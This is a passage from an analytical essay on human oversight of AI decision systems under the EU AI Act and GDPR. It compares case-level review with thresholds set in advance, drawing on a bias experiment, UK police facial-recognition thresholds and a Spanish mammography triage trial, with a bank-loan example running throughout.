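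The bank is a private company, so none of these provisions applies to its lending. They also regulate who may take a decision, not who oversees the system that takes it. Still, a consumer loan is closer to the late fee than to the vehicle fee, because the law doesn't say who must get the loan and the committee has used that freedom to set a number. The bank could easily copy the free-text field by letting applicants add a few lines about their circumstances and sending every refusal with such an entry to the loan officer. The woman with the new permanent contract could then mention it before the bank refused her.

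### Whether advance settings replace later control

In all four fields, the law expects people to set rules carefully, and it generally requires later human control as well. A passenger information unit must still review its matches even if its criteria were carefully set, and a trading firm must still monitor its algorithms even if it has set trading limits. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a lender's cut-off can even trigger the safeguards.

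German law comes closest to letting rules fixed in advance replace human oversight. Where a decision involves no discretion, a program may issue the administrative act without an official looking at it. Parliament has already determined the result in these cases, so the program makes no choice on the authority's behalf. The authority must still consider relevant facts that the person reports. In algorithmic trading, limits set in advance replace the approval of individual orders, because nobody could approve each one in time, but they don't replace supervision of the running system.

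So later control of individual results is weaker when a person can't act in time or when the result requires no judgment. Neither applies to a loan refusal, because a loan officer can reopen it the next day, and whether the applicant is a good risk remains a matter of judgment however precisely the software expresses it. If the Court of Justice used these regimes to interpret Article 14, it would have good reason to require that someone at the bank be able to reverse a refusal, but much less reason to require that someone confirm each refusal first.

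The bank may gain little by arguing that its committee's threshold is all the oversight Article 14 requires. If its software refuses applicants without meaningful human involvement and the bank relies on the contract exception in Article 22 GDPR, each refused applicant can already demand that a person intervene. The bank would still need a loan officer to handle those demands, even if a court accepted its argument about Article 14.

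## Evidence on reviewing individual outputs and on setting limits in advance

The loan officer might handle those demands badly, and a well-chosen threshold might protect more applicants than she does. Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", so it matters what each kind of control achieves in practice. Gaube and colleagues measure effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from a system. By that standard, a reviewer who catches some errors may still be ineffective, because she may introduce others.

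The least demanding form of effective oversight they describe is for a person to take over when the system fails. Picking out the wrong outputs of a system that otherwise works is harder, and it is harder still for the person and the system to do better together than either would alone. The bank's review band is worthwhile only if the loan officer achieves this last result.

### Professionals who reviewed biased recommendations

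The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether people correct an AI system that discriminates. The experiment involved 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

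In February 2023 the researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants whose performance they could measure. To simulate hiring, they counted how many sums of four numbers each person could do in five minutes. To simulate lending, they lent each person 100 units of an experimental currency, worth 4.30 euros. The loan grew to 300 units, and each borrower chose how much to return. The average was 108 units. Unlike a real bank, the researchers therefore knew how every applicant had behaved.

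They then trained two versions of an AI system for each task. The generic version used an applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. The fair version left out gender and nationality. This made it less accurate: in lending, the share of correct predictions fell from 91.7 to 84.5 per cent. (Both figures may be too high, because the researchers did not keep a separate set of data for testing.)

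Between June and August 2023, each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from the fair system and 477 from the generic one. The advice consisted of an overall grade for each applicant and a breakdown by characteristic. The researchers told people in the generic group that the system took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. To give everyone a reason to choose well, they paid each professional according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

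The professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, despite the warning.

The advice still affected whom they chose. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. Those who used the fair system showed no such preference, and those who used the generic system discriminated against women. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair one did not remove bias by nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent the generic system from causing discrimination.

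Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. The AI alone would therefore have picked better-performing applicants than the professionals did with its help. The generic system strongly favoured men and the professionals often ignored it, so they probably reduced its discrimination. But they also overrode the fair system, partly to choose the kind of applicant they preferred.

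This result is less relevant to the woman with the mistyped income than it may seem, because the professionals saw the same six characteristics that the generic system used and had no payslip or employment contract to check. In interviews with 13 of them, participants said they were better than AI at judging an applicant's particular situation, but the experiment gave them little chance to show it. It tested whether people filter out discrimination but did not test whether they can add information the system lacks, as the bank's loan officer must.

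The experiment also tested one part of a system's configuration, the data it reads. The professionals showed a gender bias when they chose without AI. Leaving gender and nationality out of the system's data removed that bias from the final choices. Gaudeul and colleagues treat this choice of data as "ex-ante" oversight, and the power to override as "ex-post" oversight. A person made the final choice in all three groups, so the experiment doesn't show what leaving out gender and nationality would have achieved without human review.

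The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The full project report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, and monitoring the results of human and AI decisions together. An experiment on case-level review thus led to a recommendation for a form of system-level supervision, covering the reviewers as well as the software.

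An American study found that people followed biased advice more readily. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, University of Washington researchers asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper, with simulated AI recommendations. Their choices mirrored the racial bias in the recommendations, even when that bias was moderate. Reliance on AI seems to vary a great deal with the task and with how people receive the advice, so it is risky to predict a loan officer's behaviour from either study.

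### Automation bias and its opposite

Gaudeul and colleagues describe their main finding as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a system's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias, which Article 14(4)(b) mentions, is the only psychological bias named in the Act, although overseers are probably prone to others. They add that the legislative history doesn't explain the choice and that, as far as they know, no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias.

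The omission could matter in practice if the software company trains loan officers only to avoid relying too much on the scores. Officers who, like the professionals in the experiment, already ignore good advice might then ignore more of it. They need to learn when the system is likely to be wrong, which is closer to ability (a) than to (b).

Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, where social and organisational conditions can contribute to it. The software company can put a warning on the loan officer's screen, but it cannot stop the bank from giving her 300 files a day or criticising her whenever she departs from a score. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias itself, since requiring awareness may not reduce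 it.

They expect even the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce, because it is difficult to prove that someone relied too much on a system unless the correct result is known. If the loan officer confirms 95 of 100 refusals, she may be pressing the button without reading, or the system may have been right 95 times. Repayment data would not show which, since the bank has reason to refuse some people who will probably repay. Planted data-entry errors avoid this problem because everyone can agree on what the officer should have noticed.

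Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards should refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI, and should hold both providers and deployers accountable. This would help, though the research does not yet give the bank a simple rule, such as a maximum number of files a day.

### The threshold for matching faces

British police searches of custody photos are an unusually well-documented example of the effect a threshold can have. The AI Act does not apply to these police forces, but the kind of system they use would be high-risk in the EU. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera, and software compares it with about 19 million custody photos and returns candidates whose similarity to the picture exceeds a threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run around 25,000 of these searches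 a month on the Police National Database.

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned a test of the algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results for 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, and a reference database of about 180,000 images. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. Any candidate in the latter group of searches was a mistake. The table shows the percentage of searches that found the right person, and the percentage that wrongly returned somebody, by the gender and ethnicity of the person searched for:

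| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong candidate, all searches | Black women | Asian women | White women | Black men | Asian men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 9.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 15.8 | 1.6 |
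| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 71.6 | 48.0 | 14.9 | 26.8 | 38.6 | 8.4 |

A mistake could make the person whose custody photo the software returns a suspect in a crime she had nothing to do with. It does not harm the unknown person in the picture, who usually belongs to the same demographic group as her.

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman is about 99 times as likely to return a wrong candidate as a search for a white woman. The exact ratio is unreliable because it may depend on a single mistake. If the volunteers accounted for similar numbers of searches, about 800 searches were for white women, and 0.1 per cent of 800 is about one. The gap itself is not in doubt, since the same calculation gives nearly 60 mistakes for Black women.

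The ratio is also a poor guide for setting the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 would make the system look more equal by reducing the ratio to about 5, but it would also raise the share of searches for Black women that return a wrong candidate from one in ten to seven in ten. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong candidates in every group.

At a threshold of 0.90, the algorithm returned no wrong candidates but missed more people it should have found, again unequally across groups. It found 98 per cent of Asian volunteers, 91 per cent of white volunteers and 87 per cent of Black volunteers. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how many errors to accept and which inequality between groups to accept.

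The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the UK's police forces, changed its facial recognition threshold twice within weeks. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the technology was biased. The NPCC then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent, which at 25,000 searches a month would mean 3,500 rather than 14,000. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* instead dates both the announcement and the reversal to November 2024.

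It is hard to judge how many correct identifications the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about eight correct identifications in every hundred. The number of results fell much more steeply in real searches, which suggests that many of the lost results were wrong, or that blurred and badly lit pictures had pushed the scores of correct matches below the new threshold. If poor pictures often had this effect, the higher threshold harmed victims of crime.

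According to Wilding and Boffey, the Home Office and the NPCC refused to say what the threshold is now. The Home Office says that at the setting the police use, the algorithm returns the true match in over 99 per cent of searches where there is one. In the laboratory's table, this share reaches 99 per cent only at thresholds of 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least about one in ten searches for a Black woman who is not in the database returns a wrong candidate. The rate could be higher in real searches, because the police database is about a hundred times as large as the test database and so contains many more people who might resemble the person in the picture.

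This is strong evidence that a setting can do what case-level review can't easily do, since changing one number greatly reduced a bias nationwide. It is also a warning about the cycle of inspection and revision that Baum and colleagues recommend, because the police inspected the system, found a harmful pattern and revised the setting, then revised it again for reasons unrelated to that harm. Officers who missed their leads could complain at once, but people who had wrongly appeared in search results may never have known. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, could have spoken for them, but according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it had not heard of the bias until about a year later.

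The police rely on human review of each potential match to make the lower threshold acceptable. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer visually assess every potential match, and that officers must look for other evidence before they act. This resembles the two-person check in Article 14(5) of the AI Act, but that article requires the two people to verify the match separately. The National Physical Laboratory did not test how many wrong matches the two reviewers catch.

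HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, later looked at how these safeguards work and reported in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but Biometric Update reports that roughly a third of officers thought it did or were unsure. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year.

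LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found a few cases in which officers had relied too heavily on facial recognition software and taken inappropriate action. Police forces are supposed to audit 1 per cent of their searches. Only 12 of 43 had audited at least that many, and 22 had sent incomplete figures or none. Seven had not appointed an auditor, and in two others the auditor could not access the database.

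This does not prove that the reviewers fail. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from these searches, and the inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any. But many forces don't complete their audits, so the lack of reported mistakes is only weak evidence that there were few. The NPCC accepted a known increase in wrong candidates in return for more leads, and relied on the reviewers as a second safeguard although nobody had properly measured their performance.

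The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant difference between demographic groups. If this proves true in operation, the better algorithm will have removed much of the dilemma in choosing a threshold. The police would still have to choose one, but lowering it would no longer expose some groups to so much more risk than others.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

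In breast cancer screening, two radiologists often read each mammogram independently, although most women who attend do not have cancer. Software could save hospitals a great deal of work if it could safely clear the women at lowest risk. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the AITIC trial, which tested this in Córdoba, Spain.

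The trial included 31,301 women who had routine mammograms between March 2022 and January 2024. Each examination went through two procedures in parallel. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read it without knowing each other's conclusions. In the other, an AI system assessed it first. If the system rated the risk as low, the result counted as normal without any human reading. Otherwise, two radiologists read the examination with AI support. The trial tested for non-inferiority, which means that the new procedure may not perform worse than the standard one by more than a margin set beforehand.

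The researchers had evidence for their cut-off before they relied on it. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* reports that an earlier study had tried AI triage on 15,987 pairs of examinations from 2015 and 2016. Radiologists had already read these, so the software could not affect anyone's care. The researchers then publicly registered a plan, listed in CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, for radiologists to read only examinations that the AI system scored above 7. They expected this to cut the workload by more than half without worsening cancer detection or recall rates (how often doctors ask women to return for further tests).

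The bank's committee could likewise test a threshold on old cases, state in advance what result would count as success, and then run the new rule alongside the existing one. This would take longer than an afternoon, but it would make the threshold much easier to defend than one the committee had only discussed.

AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI system removed two-thirds of the examinations from human reading. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the radiologists' workload fell by more than 60 per cent and cancer detection rose by over 15 per cent. Recalls also rose, by around 14 per cent.

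The AI system may have missed cancers that radiologists would have found, even though detection rose overall. Suppose standard reading would find 200 cancers and the new procedure would find 230. The new procedure might find 40 cancers that standard reading would miss, while the AI system clears 10 women whose cancers standard reading would find. The programme would be better overall, but those 10 women would be worse off. Similarly, a threshold at the bank can improve the overall result and still fail the applicant with the new employment contract.

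The increase in detected cancers probably came from the AI support that radiologists had when reading the remaining third of examinations, and is unlikely to have come from leaving the low-risk ones unread. A hospital could in principle use that support and still have someone read every mammogram, but it would save much less work. The trial justifies leaving examinations unread only as a way to save radiologists' time without making the programme worse overall.

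During the trial, radiologists still read every examination under the standard procedure, so they had a chance to find a visible cancer in an examination the AI system had cleared. A hospital that adopts the new procedure loses this protection, along with the easiest way to find out whether the AI system has got worse. Checking a sample would be of limited help. Suppose one in 2,000 of the cleared examinations contains a cancer that a radiologist could see. If the AI system clears 20,000 examinations a year and radiologists read a random 1,000 of them, the chance that the sample contains any such cancer is only about 39 per cent (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰).

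The hospital would therefore also need to follow up the women it clears and count interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed before the next screening. These include cancers that both procedures missed, which a comparison of detection rates leaves out. AuntMinnie mentions a 2026 Swedish study in which AI-supported screening reduced interval cancers, but the result for one procedure does not establish the rate for another.

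The trial bears on Wojdyło's rule that a person must assess each irreversible output beforehand. A woman whom the AI system wrongly clears may lose months of treatment that she cannot get back, and she has no reason to challenge the result because she thinks she is healthy. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid the trial's procedure, even though it found more cancers than having two radiologists read every scan. Wojdyło could reply that the hospital should keep both the AI support and the human reading, but where radiologists are scarce, that might mean screening fewer women.

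Still, the trial gives little support to a bank that wants to refuse people automatically. Under the new procedure, the AI system decided alone only when it found nothing of concern, and two radiologists read every other examination. The closest equivalent at the bank would be to automatically approve everyone with a score below 0.20 and have a loan officer read the other 1,900 applications.

The trial also suggests that reviewers can correct a system when they have the right skills and information. The AI system left roughly 10,000 examinations for the radiologists. Screening usually finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred, so the great majority of these women must have been healthy. Recalls rose only moderately, so the radiologists must have cleared most of the women whom the software had not cleared. They had years of training and could examine the images, whereas the professionals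 in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw only a few characteristics that the software had already taken into account.

### What nobody tested on the same task

These cases are not a sound basis for comparing the reliability of settings and people, because the tasks, the people and the harms are all different. Comparing the professionals who failed to correct a biased system with the cut-off that worked in Córdoba would suggest that settings are more reliable, while comparing the radiologists with the police threshold would suggest the opposite.

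The individual studies don't compare the two kinds of control either. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, no group left the decision to the software. The figures on the police threshold show how many searches returned a potential match, but not how well officers told correct matches from incorrect ones at each setting. In Córdoba, the new procedure removed human reading for some women and added AI support for the others, so the overall result combines the two effects. None of these studies involved an AI agent, so they can't test the argument that agents act too often for anyone to review each action.

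A threshold also affects the reviewer's task, so the two are difficult to measure separately. With 3,500 potential matches a month, officers can spend four times as long on each as with 14,000. But if nearly all the 3,500 are correct, officers may get used to confirming them and miss the rare mistake. A reviewer's accuracy at one threshold is therefore an unreliable guide to her accuracy at another.

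*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests comparing different designs for human oversight in controlled studies. Researchers could also observe overseers monitoring a system for a set period and record whether they notice errors and override the right outputs. Both approaches require people who know how to run experiments, and the results may not apply in other settings. A bank would also have to decide whether to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff.

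A large bank could run a useful version of the comparison by randomly dividing 10,000 applicants into four equal groups, with a threshold of 0.20 for two groups and 0.30 for the other two. At each threshold, a loan officer would review the refusals in one group but not the other. The bank would also lend to a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse, to estimate wrongful refusals. A year or two later, it could compare wrongful refusals, defaults and hours of work across the four groups, and check whether recent immigrants had fared worse than others in any of them. It would then know whether 475 hours of review protect more applicants than a different threshold, and whether the answer changes when it does both.
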